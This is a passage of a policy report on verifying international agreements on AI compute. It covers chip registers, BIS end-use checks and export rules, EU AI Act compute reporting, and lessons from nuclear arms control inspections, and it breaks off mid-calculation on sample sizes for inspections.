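# Routine Verification and Monitoring under International Agreements on AI Compute

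## What an agreement on AI compute would ask inspectors to check

Several research groups have proposed an international agreement under which governments would limit, or at least disclose, the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) work. The agreement would cover AI compute, meaning the specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI systems and the processing those chips do. A member state might accept a limit on the processing used for any one AI system, or promise to tell the other members where its chips are and what they are used for. The other members would want evidence that it was keeping these commitments. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps an agreed rule. Monitoring is the continuing collection of data used for verification.

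As of late November 2026, no agreement known to be in force sends international inspectors into AI data centres. There are only proposals, which borrow heavily from nuclear and chemical arms control. A recurring model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear technology to military use. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examines the agency's methods one by one to see what AI inspectors might reuse.

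### Why the proposals count chips

Developers build AI systems from data, algorithms and compute. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a study from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue that compute is the easiest of these to place checkable controls on, because chips are physical objects. Data and algorithms are information, so a copy takes up almost no space, and an inspector could search a building for a long time without showing that it contains none.

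The structure of the AI chip industry makes verification easier. AI chips are much better suited to AI work than other hardware, so a developer cannot easily manage without them, and few firms make them. Taiwan produces most of the world's supply, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The largest projects also need many chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND that is not yet formally peer reviewed, defines large-scale AI work as the use of thousands of high-end chips over several months. It adds that leading developers were already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025. Clusters of that size need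 big buildings and a lot of electricity, so other states can follow the broad outline of such investments from outside.

Baker and colleagues prefer counting compute to auditing electricity, because electricity has so many other uses that inspectors would end up looking into a great deal of activity unrelated to AI. Auditing electricity would still be possible in principle.

These proposals repeatedly use two units, the FLOP and the H100-equivalent. A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A training run is the process by which a developer sets a model's internal parameters, and its size is the total number of FLOP it takes. An H100-equivalent measures capacity. It is the speed of one NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip, which Scher and colleagues put at 989 trillion operations a second in a standard 16-bit number format. Capacity multiplied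 by time gives the largest training run that a set of chips could have completed. Sixteen H100s at their full rated speed would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and about two years to perform 10^24. A thousand of them would reach 10^24 in twelve days. Real clusters run well below their rated speed, so all these times would be longer, but the relation between capacity and time is why inspectors would count chips to check a rule about the size of training runs.

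### Declared and undeclared uses

Almost every proposal starts with a declaration, a party's formal statement of its chips, sites and uses. A declared facility is a site that appears in the declaration and is open to inspection. The inspecting party (a state or an international body) has to check that the declared uses are as stated and within the rules, and that the inspected party has left nothing out. These are different jobs, and Baker and colleagues separate them more clearly than earlier work did.

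Each job involves checking for two kinds of violation. A declaration can be false, as when an operator reports weather modelling while training a large AI system. It can also be true but describe a breach, as when an operator openly reports a model that lacked a required approval and hopes nobody notices. Undeclared work might run on chips that inspectors already know about, or on a whole cluster at a site they don't know about. If inspectors can rule out all four possibilities, it follows that no large-scale violation has taken place. In practice, each of the four findings comes with some doubt, and Baker and colleagues suggest that a state might settle for about 90 per cent confidence.

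A government that wanted to cheat would pick whichever of the four routes carried the lowest risk of discovery, so excellent instruments in declared data centres add little if nobody is looking for hidden ones. A party could also combine a little unreported work at a known site with a little at an unknown one, each below the level that inspectors can detect. To allow for this, Baker and colleagues propose setting the threshold for each check lower than the limit in the overall rule.

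Inspectors would check declared uses mostly through routine inspections, which are visits under a standing schedule or quota that imply no suspicion. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) reports that the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities, which gives a sense of the scale such work can reach. A challenge inspection is a visit that a party demands because it suspects a breach, and it is one of the few ways to get inside a site that the other side never declared. Challenge inspections are a weak tool, however, because states have tended not to demand them when the suspected violator had a great power's backing, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe.

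That leaves much of the search for hidden sites to national technical means, a state's own satellites, sensors and other intelligence, which it can use without the observed state's permission. The Uppsala data on arms control agreements include seventeen clauses that protect this kind of monitoring. Ten forbid a party to interfere with the other side's technical means, seven forbid concealment, and all are in treaties between two parties. If an AI agreement with many members included such a clause, it would be the first of its kind in that record. But Harack and colleagues point out that outside observation reveals investment in chips and power supply, and very little about what the chips compute.

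### Three kinds of rule and the evidence for each

A cap on the number of chips a state may own is the simplest rule to check, because inspectors do not need to know what the chips are doing. They need a physical count that matches the declaration, records from manufacturers and sellers that match the count, and some assurance that the state has no other chips. The MIRI draft has a related rule that forbids any party to keep a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a declared facility, though the draft does not cap ownership. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would break the rule by accident. A party could try to evade the rule by splitting a large cluster into small ones, so the draft treats chips as a single cluster if they are in the same place or connected by a fast enough data link.

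To verify a cap on the size of training runs, inspectors would also need evidence of what the chips were used for. They can estimate from the number of chips at a site how much training could have happened there, but the chips may instead have been used for inference, which means running a finished model, for example to answer customers' questions. Andersson Sundén and colleagues see this as a difference from older arms control, because the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, while a cluster of AI chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Scher and colleagues would require the developer to hand over the training code, the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP before a run begins, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Baker and colleagues suggest that, after a run, inspectors could repeat parts of the declared computation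 on trusted machines to see whether they get the same result. Inspectors could also compare the amount of processing declared for a site with the amount its chips could have done, a method known as compute accounting.

A duty to test models before wide release also raises the problem of establishing which model is running. Baker and colleagues give the example of a test that measures whether a model would make weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain, where a bad result would block large-scale deployment until the developer had reduced the risk. Inspectors would need the test result, proof that the model they tested is the one now in service, and grounds for believing that no untested model is running at scale elsewhere. Testing the public product from the outside would not be enough, because some deployments never become public and a dishonest developer could recognise the test questions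 and route them to a safer model.

In such tests, the developer wants to keep its model secret, and the inspecting party may need to hide its questions. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) explains that the questions may need to be hidden partly because a good test of knowledge about biological weapons itself contains such knowledge, and partly because a developer who knew them could prepare a model to pass.

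Even perfect evidence of compliance with any of these rules would not show whether the rule serves its purpose. Inspectors could prove that a training run stayed below a FLOP limit without anyone knowing whether the resulting model is safe. Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit what AI systems can do, but use FLOP limits because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

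### The main proposals

The MIRI draft, published in November 2025, is the most detailed treaty text and the most restrictive. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Existing models would have a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP of further training (post-training). The draft adds this limit because developers had already released the parameters of many large models, and a treaty cannot recall them but can try to prevent large modifications. The ceilings are low. By the draft's count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025.

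Compute thresholds would also become less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite research showing that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 4 × 10^21 in five years, which is below the level at which the draft agreement requires even a report. They would therefore restrict research on algorithms as well and let a technical body lower the thresholds, which makes the agreement far more intrusive than a count of chips. Given the same trend, Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement can hold back a fixed level of ability indefinitely. They see verification more modestly, as a way to understand the newest systems and prepare defences before others can copy them.

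Their own proposal consists of six layers, each of which could in principle check compliance by itself:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that tap the data passing between chips
- sensors that record physical signals such as power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- the work of national intelligence agencies

The last three could start with little preparation, but their reliability depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The first three could provide firmer evidence, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could circumvent them until engineers have made substantial progress.

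In the Oxford Martin report, Harack and colleagues compare five families of agreement, from sharing knowledge to regulating AI, and assess whether states could verify each one now or after five years of serious effort. They conclude that states could not now verify rules on computations in data centres, the family that matters most here, but could after the five years. They base the five-year conclusion on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to spread a training run over many small sites with little loss. For AI-enabled weapons, they expect only limited verification even after five years.

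To consider who should inspect, Andersson Sundén and colleagues, writing for the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, examined 99 verification arrangements in 33 arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015. The parties inspected each other in 95 per cent of cases under two-party treaties, while an international body carried out inspections in almost half of cases under treaties with more parties. They propose a new organisation with a hybrid design. A permanent network would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud services, and inspectors would visit the largest facilities routinely and others when the data looked odd. Certain anomalies would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no government would have to make the accusation. This directly addresses the reluctance that weakened challenge inspections in the past, but it depends heavily on how the trigger is calibrated,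 which the paper leaves to later work. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues from the same research event, proposes starting with domestic oversight of AI laboratories by governments while states build the international body.

### What exists, and whether states would agree

Some of the technology is already on the market. Confidential computing, a feature of recent NVIDIA chips, lets one party run an agreed program on another's private data and see only the result. Harack describes a demonstration in which the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined inspected each other's code and then ran it on data that each side kept hidden. He considers the method good enough for commercial models. He would not trust it against a determined effort to break it by the United States or China, and an agreement would have to work despite those two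 states' distrust of each other. Stronger versions of confidential computing, and the taps and sensors that Baker and colleagues describe, still need years of work. Governments that check chips today do so to enforce their own export controls.

The political obstacles may be larger. Scher and colleagues say the political will for their agreement does not exist, and the Uppsala paper sets the question aside. States fear that inspectors would expose weaknesses in their military and industrial systems, and firms fear for their trade secrets. At a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed, by Trump's account, to establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no detail on their content, timing or application. A second understanding, that humans must stay involved in military decisions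 that use AI, appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the same report, Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. An emergency channel for AI incidents was not yet operational, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), and none of these reports mentions inspectors.

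Researchers have kept preparing regardless. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published days after the summit, explores what the two countries could verify together and where the limits lie. The argument for doing this work before governments ask for it is that their attitudes can change quickly. Baker and colleagues recall that the Cuban Missile Crisis pushed the United States and the Soviet Union into cooperation that had seemed out of reach, and they think a serious AI accident or near miss could have a similar effect. If the Oxford estimate of five years is roughly right, governments that waited for such a shock before preparing could agree on rules for data centres well before they could check compliance.

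## Checks on AI chips that governments already carry out

The closest thing to a routine inspection of AI compute today is the end-use check, in which US officials visit a foreign company or institute that has bought, or wants to buy, goods under US export control. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses AI chip exports, runs these checks for all the goods it controls, including firearms, so only some of them concern computing. The checks enforce US law and are not part of any arms control treaty.

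### How an end-use check works

In a pre-licence check, officials try to find out whether the buyer is reliable. In a post-shipment verification, an official visits the buyer's premises to confirm that the goods arrived and that the buyer is using them as the licence allows. For AI servers, the official could compare the machines in the room with the licence papers, but would learn little about what the machines had computed since delivery, because the racks look much the same whatever they run.

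BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the twelve months to September 2025, all but 54 of them after shipment, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. The total for 2022 was just over 1,100, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Sees Surge in Completed End-Use Checks in China* (2023). The 2025 number is still small, averaging about 25 checks per country across all controlled goods, while BIS handles some 30,500 licence applications a year. The IAEA does more checking than this for nuclear material alone.

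Export control officers, whom BIS posts to US embassies and consulates, made about 88 per cent of the 2025 checks. *New Era for Export Enforcement Likely to Endure, Official Says*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, puts their number at eleven, in nine locations, apparently in late 2023. If the number had stayed at eleven, each officer would have made an average of nearly 150 checks in 2025, or about three a week. Other staff make the remaining checks. In a review of firearms exports, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that employees of a trade agency were making some checks without guidance from BIS, and warned that monitoring could be inconsistent between countries. A difference in results between two countries may therefore only reflect who made the checks.

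American officers have no authority on foreign soil, so a host government can stop a check by not arranging it. When BIS cannot complete a check, it puts the company on the Unverified List, a supplement to the end-user regulations in BIS's *Part 744 Control Policy*. A listed company loses the exceptions that let some goods reach it without an individual licence. Before it can receive goods that need no licence, it must sign a statement promising, among other things, to cooperate with end-use checks. Listing means that BIS could not confirm that the company was what it claimed to be, and is not a finding of guilt.

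In October 2022 BIS set deadlines for foreign governments that obstruct its checks. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022) describes the policy, which was set out in a memorandum from Matthew Axelrod, then the official in charge of export enforcement. If a government prevents a check on a company for 60 days, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Unverified List. After another 60 days without a check, it starts the process for the Entity List, whose members need a licence for most or all controlled goods and usually do not get one. A company can therefore lose its American suppliers because its government blocked a check, so it has a strong reason to ask the government to let the inspectors in.

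### The understanding with China

American checks in China began after President Clinton's visit to Beijing in June 1998, and most of the first hundred were on high-performance computers. The Commerce Department called the hundredth check a good sign of cooperation. A few years later, however, the United States said China had frustrated the department's teams for years, according to *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says* (2004).

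In April 2004, China's vice minister of commerce and the American under secretary, Kenneth Juster, exchanged letters setting out an understanding on end-use visits, which were meant to confirm that the intended recipients were using controlled goods for the intended purposes. The understanding set procedures for the visits and gave the two ministries a way to consult when other problems arose. By October, Juster was telling reporters that visits had become more routine. They applied to only a small part of trade, since licensed goods made up about $2.4 billion of the roughly $41 billion that American companies exported to China in 2005.

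The two ministries reviewed their progress in April 2006. In the announcement, BIS (2006) described full implementation of the understanding as essential to civilian high-technology trade, which suggests that it was not yet fully implemented. The ministries also set up a joint working group on high-technology trade. Its work included speeding up review of the end-user and end-use certificates that China's Ministry of Commerce issues, according to *China High Technology Trade*. The arrangement therefore had procedures, a place to take complaints and some regular paperwork, which is much of what a small inspection treaty would need.

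None of that kept the visits going when relations worsened. The 60-day policy of October 2022 responded to governments that would not let checks proceed. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China* (2022) gives China as the example of a country where a sustained lack of cooperation could put a company on the Entity List. BIS noticed greater openness by December, and by June 2023 Export Compliance Daily was reporting a surge in completed checks. The threat of listing probably helped, but China also lifted its pandemic restrictions in December 2022, which would have made visits easier.

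In August 2023 BIS removed 27 Chinese entities from the Unverified List. Later that month the US and Chinese governments held the first meeting of a new group for exchanging information on export enforcement. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the American side had been clear about how it expected end-use checks to happen (Export Compliance Daily, 2023). China had alternated between obstructing the visits and allowing them routinely, and access improved each time after a high-level meeting or a threat to trade. This record does not show whether the goods subject to inspection were more or less likely to be misused in the years when China refused access.

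### Conditions on sales of the H200

In January 2026 BIS began reviewing applications to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, instead of starting from a presumption of refusal (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The H200 has about the same processing speed as the H100 and more memory. The policy covers chips with memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second and total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is roughly the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 working in 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 989 × 16, or about 15,800.

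The exporter has to certify a long list of facts. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than stated in the application. For each product, the total processing performance sent to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to American customers. The buyer must describe its physical security and how it screens customers to keep military users from accessing the chips remotely. The exporter must name any intended remote users in eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. A buyer that rents out computing power must commit not to pass models trained on the chips to anyone BIS does not know about.

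These are mostly checks on paper, and the one physical test takes place before the chips leave the United States. The rule sets no schedule of visits after delivery. BIS promises to confirm the certifications routinely, "using any methods it deems appropriate", which allows end-use checks but does not require them. Individual licences also carry their own conditions. According to a congressional summary in Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026), Nvidia showed the proposed conditions to Alibaba and ByteDance, and Chinese companies suggested edits. It is not clear whether the Commerce Department accepted any. The customers' comments reached the regulator through the seller, whereas a party inspected under a treaty would expect to negotiate its terms.

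A government could not accurately count the chips in China from licences alone. The House Foreign Affairs Committee revealed in November 2026 that the administration had approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Yet in July the under secretary of commerce, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that exports of H200s to China had so far been "minimal", as reported in AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Both statements can be true, because an approval only permits shipment and the committee's figure covers more than the H200. Khaleej Times also recounts a Reuters report that a Chinese university with deep ties to the military bought H200s in October despite being on a US blacklist.

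Some engineers and legislators would rather have the chips report their own location. In December 2025 Nvidia described optional software that lets data centre operators monitor their chips, including where they are. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of location check for exported AI chips. The published H200 rule contains no such requirement.

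### Data centres in third countries

BIS says that it concluded technology agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia in 2025 under "strong security conditions", but its annual report does not list the conditions. Since July 2026, approved organisations in the Emirates have been able to receive advanced chips without a licence for each transaction, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026). These organisations include Emirati government agencies and eight American companies. The Emirati AI firm G42 and its subsidiary Core42 have approval for 270 days, after which they must either become "U.S. companies" or apply again. BIS judges such applications partly on the applicant's record of compliance.

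A programme from 2024 came much closer to inspection. It let data centres abroad apply for a general authorisation to receive American chips. According to Silicon's *US Moves To Facilitate AI Chip Shipments To Middle East*, applicants had to disclose their current and potential customers, report regularly and accept on-site inspections by US officials. The host government might also have to give assurances. In November 2026 BIS removed the programme from its regulations, along with the wider AI export rules it had said in May 2025 it would not enforce.

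The same November rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), covers more than the old programme but depends on companies to do most of the checking. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide a large amount of computing to companies from China, Macau or any other place under a US arms embargo. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts at about 750 H100s. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China.

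The BIS threshold is generous by the standards of the treaty proposals. At full rated speed, the 750 H100s it allows would reach the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in a little over two weeks, and the draft would allow only 16 H100s outside a declared facility. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that the BIS threshold counts capacity at separate sites together if the sites are linked to operate as a single pool, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting the work between linked buildings.

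A supplier must obtain information about how the data centre screens its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses or is unable to provide this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Inspectors, by contrast, usually have to find evidence of a breach before anyone is penalised. The control also continues after delivery, so an operator that begins to serve a large Chinese customer years later needs new authorisation even if it took no part in the original sale, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

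The most regular data will cover shipments to five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Shipments there now need a licence unless the recipient or its parent company is American, and suppliers who use that exemption must report every month. Each report must give the parties and their parent companies, the destination, the product, the quantity, the total processing performance and the date, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Malaysia's trade minister has separately announced that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. If Malaysia does this, somebody could compare the disclosures with the suppliers' reports, although no published arrangement provides for it.

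The November rule may not last in its present form. BIS is taking comments until January 2027, and the rule's legal basis can be disputed. BIS had earlier advised that the export regulations did not cover selling computing capacity, because the provider sends no goods, software or technology to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) observes that BIS had also supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, which implies that it once thought it needed the legislation.

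### The European duty to report large models

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates models rather than chips. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold, or of learning that the model will pass it. Developers plan their computing in advance, so in many cases they will know before training ends. A developer may argue that its model does not pose such a risk despite passing the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model that nobody reported.

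The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents and information. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. For the evaluation, it can require access to the model through a software interface or to its source code. It can also order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

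This binding rule on reporting training compute applies in 27 states and covers American and Chinese developers who offer models in the EU. It resembles a declaration under the proposed treaties, except that the reports go from companies to a regulator, not from one government to another. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which are the ones a rival state would most want to know about. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP is at ten times the MIRI ceiling, but in the EU its developer can continue as long as it notifies the Commission and takes on further safety duties.

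### What kind of baseline these checks can build

The arrangements differ in who can get inside, what the checks reveal and who learns the results.

| Arrangement | Who may enter | What it reveals | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-use checks | US officials, if the host government agrees | Location, and visible use on the day | BIS; the public gets totals |
| H200 licences | No scheduled visits in the published rule | Chip performance, named users | BIS and other US agencies |
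| 2024 data centre programme (now removed) | US officials, if the operator agrees | Location, customers and business activities | The US government |
| November 2026 data centre rule | Mainly companies checking their customers | Who rents computing, and how much | Suppliers, and BIS through reports and licences |
| EU AI Act | The Commission, through access to the model | Size of training run, model behaviour | The Commission; the public gets a list of models |

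None of these checks is reciprocal. Chinese officials do not visit American data centres in return for end-use checks in China. The 2004 understanding gave China faster trade and a place to complain, but no inspections of its own. Beijing collects no comparable record of American chips, so it has no baseline for judging an alarming report about the United States. Washington's record is incomplete, because it covers the chips that China buys from American suppliers but not those that Chinese companies such as Huawei design for themselves.

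BIS can learn from its own files how trade in controlled chips normally runs, including how many units go where, how long a licence or visit usually takes, and how often goods are missing when an officer arrives. Monthly reports from the five high-risk countries should add much more detail from 2027. But these reports will describe shipments to American-owned recipients, and Chinese customers trying to hide their purchases are more likely to use other recipients. BIS also chooses which deliveries to check, so the share of bad results in its files is a poor guide to the share among all deliveries.

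Refusals are harder to interpret. A sudden refusal would be a strong warning in an inspection system that had run smoothly for years. But visits in China have stalled and resumed as relations with the United States worsened and improved, so BIS might learn nothing about the chips from a refusal during a tariff dispute. The 60-day policy lets officials act on a delay without first deciding what it means, but it does not help them work out the reason for it.

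The results of these checks also stay largely with the inspecting government. Outsiders see annual totals, occasional prosecutions and audits such as the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which examined the use of end-use checks to detect violations of the controls on Russia and Belarus. A third government could not look up a Chinese data centre's inspection history to judge whether an accusation against it was plausible. The operator could not easily cite past clean visits in its own defence either, unless BIS chose to confirm them.

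The European notifications could build a different record, showing how often developers train very large models and how accurately they predict the computing they need. This record will cover commercial products and may become a good one. By combining it with American export files, a government could learn roughly where many of the chips are and which large models companies have brought to market. The government still would not know whether the chips in a given building were used last month to serve customers or to train an undeclared model, which is the question most likely to matter in a crisis.

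## The declaration and the opening inventory

A government can use export files and company reports to compile a partial list of another country's chips without that country's help. An inspection agreement would start from a fuller list, which the inspected party draws up and the inspecting party then checks. This report calls the first verified count the opening inventory. Arms control treaties call the visits that check it baseline inspections, using "baseline" to mean a count on a single date. This report keeps that word for a much larger record, built up over years, of what compliant activity normally looks like and how much it varies. That record might help in a crisis.

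### First counts in the missile treaties

In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished a class of ground-launched missiles (Reagan Library, 1987). An accompanying memorandum listed every such missile and launcher that each side possessed on 1 November. Within 30 days of the treaty taking effect, each side had to send a list updated to the day it took effect. Between day 30 and day 90, the other side's inspectors could visit all the listed bases and support sites, except missile factories, and check the new list against what they found. These baseline inspections took place in 1988 (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation). Having two lists made it harder to hide missiles before the inspectors arrived, because each side could ask about any difference between the other's lists.

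Another rule allowed the missiles only at listed places or in transit between them, and required each journey to end within 25 days. A photograph of a missile anywhere else would have been evidence of a breach, regardless of why it was there.

The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which limited long-range weapons, followed the same pattern more slowly. According to an analysis published by the Federation of American Scientists, its baseline inspections fell between day 45 and day 165. The original data dated from September 1990, but the treaty took effect only in 1994, so inspectors depended on an update due 30 days after it took effect. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) note in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* that the START I inspection protocol ran to 74 pages.

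New START, which took effect in February 2011 and has since expired, added a unique identifier for every missile and bomber. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *New START Overview* explains that the other side could use it to follow each weapon from production to dismantlement. The first data exchange was due within 45 days. Each side handed over about 100 pages, according to Brookings' *One Year After New START's Signature*. A register of chips with serial numbers would work in much the same way but would be far longer.

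### The IAEA's initial report and design checks

The IAEA has to track material that moves through working plants, so it needs to know how the plants work as well as what is in them. It depends on states for both. In a guide for member states, the IAEA says the quality and timeliness of their declarations strongly affect how efficiently it can inspect.

INFCIRC/153, the standard text for the IAEA's agreements with states that have no nuclear weapons, requires an initial report on all nuclear material within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. The agency uses this report to set up a single inventory for the country, which it keeps current with later reports and its own checks. At this stage, inspectors may go to any location where the initial report, or an inspection made to check it, indicates that there is nuclear material. Once the state and the agency have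 agreed on "strategic points" in each plant, routine inspectors may go only to those points. If an AI agreement limited inspectors to agreed points from the first day, they would lose their best opportunity to inspect other locations.

The state also describes each facility's purpose, capacity, location, layout and procedures for tracking material. Inspectors may visit to confirm that the building matches the description, a check called design information verification. The agency uses the description to decide where to measure, when to take inventories, and where to place seals and cameras. For a new plant, the state must supply the description as early as possible before nuclear material arrives. The agency reexamines the description when operating conditions change.

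For a data centre, the equivalent would be plans showing the server positions, network links, entrances, cooling and power supply. The power supply offers a rough check on the number of chips. Scher and colleagues put the consumption of one H100 at 700 watts, so 20,000 of them would need 14 megawatts, plus whatever the servers and cooling use. If the building had a 100-megawatt supply, inspectors would want to know what the rest was for. The operator might explain that it was for a planned expansion, and could then add the expansion to the plans.

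### Article V of the MIRI draft

Article V of the MIRI draft treaty proposes a similar procedure for chips. It covers clusters above the limit of 16 H100-equivalents, which applies to memory as well as computing capacity. Two eight-chip H100 servers would be exactly at the limit and could stay outside the system. Three in one building would exceed it, as would a single GB200 NVL72, which holds 72 of Nvidia's newer chips.

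Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each party has to find all covered clusters on its territory and bring them into declared facilities. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could usually stay where they are, under private ownership, once they had monitoring equipment. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 would move to larger monitored sites, and their owners could go on using them remotely. A party may not spread its chips over so many places that nobody could monitor them all. The draft also suggests inspectors should be able to get from an airport with scheduled international flights to any cluster within 12 hours.

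By the same deadline, each party submits a register to the treaty's technical body. The register gives the location, type and quantity of the chips, any serial numbers, and the connections between the chips. The party must update it at least every 90 days, whereas the parties to INF and New START exchanged data every six months.

A party must also give 14 days' notice before it moves any AI chips, at home or abroad, and wait for the technical body's approval. Inspectors may watch the move. The INF Treaty was more lenient, since a party could report a missile's move up to 48 hours after it ended. Broken chips stay on the register, counted as working, until the technical body certifies their destruction, and nobody may salvage parts from them without permission.

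The 120-day deadline conflicts with the draft's timetable for finding chips. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues expect authorities to register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They allow two years for clusters between 16 and 100. Moving the chips could also take longer than finding them, because the receiving sites may need more space. The first register would therefore be incomplete even if every government acted in good faith. An inspector who found an unlisted cluster of 50 chips in the sixth month could not tell from the omission alone whether somebody had hidden it or the authorities had not yet reached it.

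Scher and colleagues expect most of the world's AI chips to be in relatively few large sites, so an early register could still cover most of the computing capacity. They also discuss staged deadlines, starting with the largest data centres, but worry that these would give states more opportunities to hide chips. I think staged deadlines are better than a single date that, according to the draft, parties are not expected to meet, because a missed deadline would then suggest a problem.

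### Keeping the register up to date

Chips arrive, fail and move, so the register would be out of date within days unless somebody recorded each change. The IAEA's system of accounting for nuclear material is a model for doing this. Inspectors start with the last physical count, add what has come in and subtract what has gone out. They compare the result, called the book inventory, with a new physical count. The difference is called "material unaccounted for".

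Suppose a data centre starts with 20,000 verified chips. Over the next 90 days, 1,200 arrive, 700 leave for another declared site, and inspectors watch the destruction of 150 broken ones. The register should now show 20,350 chips. If a full count finds 20,338, twelve are unaccounted for.

Inspectors would also check each change against records from other sites. The 1,200 arrivals should match departures from a factory or another site, with the same serial numbers, and the 700 departures should be recorded as arrivals elsewhere. Senders' and receivers' records sometimes differ, and the IAEA's accounts have a separate line for these differences.

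Chips are easier to account for than nuclear material in one respect. Measurements of uranium or plutonium always have some error, so the IAEA reports the amount unaccounted for with limits of accuracy. Chips can be counted exactly, so the expected difference between the records and the count is zero. The twelve missing chips therefore need an explanation, which may turn out to be a clerical mistake.

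If one chip in a hundred failed each quarter, a site with 20,000 chips would collect 200 broken ones between updates. If the operator could write these off by itself, it could also report working chips as broken and take them away. Supervised destruction prevents this, but the operator has to store the broken chips until inspectors come. Repairs would also be slower, since returning a faulty chip to its maker is a transfer and needs 14 days' notice.

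The missile treaties required less record-keeping than this. *New START Treaty Implementation Update* reports over 2,300 notifications since that treaty took effect, in addition to a full database every six months. The data centre in the example had 2,050 changes in a single quarter, although one notice could cover a whole batch of chips.

### How many chips inspectors would need to check

The missile treaties dealt with fairly small numbers. The two sides eliminated 2,692 missiles under the INF Treaty, according to the Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, and START I covered 70 sites in four former Soviet republics. A single large data centre can hold many times more chips than the number of INF missiles, so inspectors would probably check a random sample of the chips. The IAEA's standard text also recommends random sampling to keep costs down.

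Suppose that the register lists N chips and D of them are missing. Inspectors choose n entries at random and look for those chips. Each missing chip has a chance of n/N of being in the sample, so the probability that the sample contains none of them is about (1 − n/N)^D. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, this probability must be 0.05, which gives:

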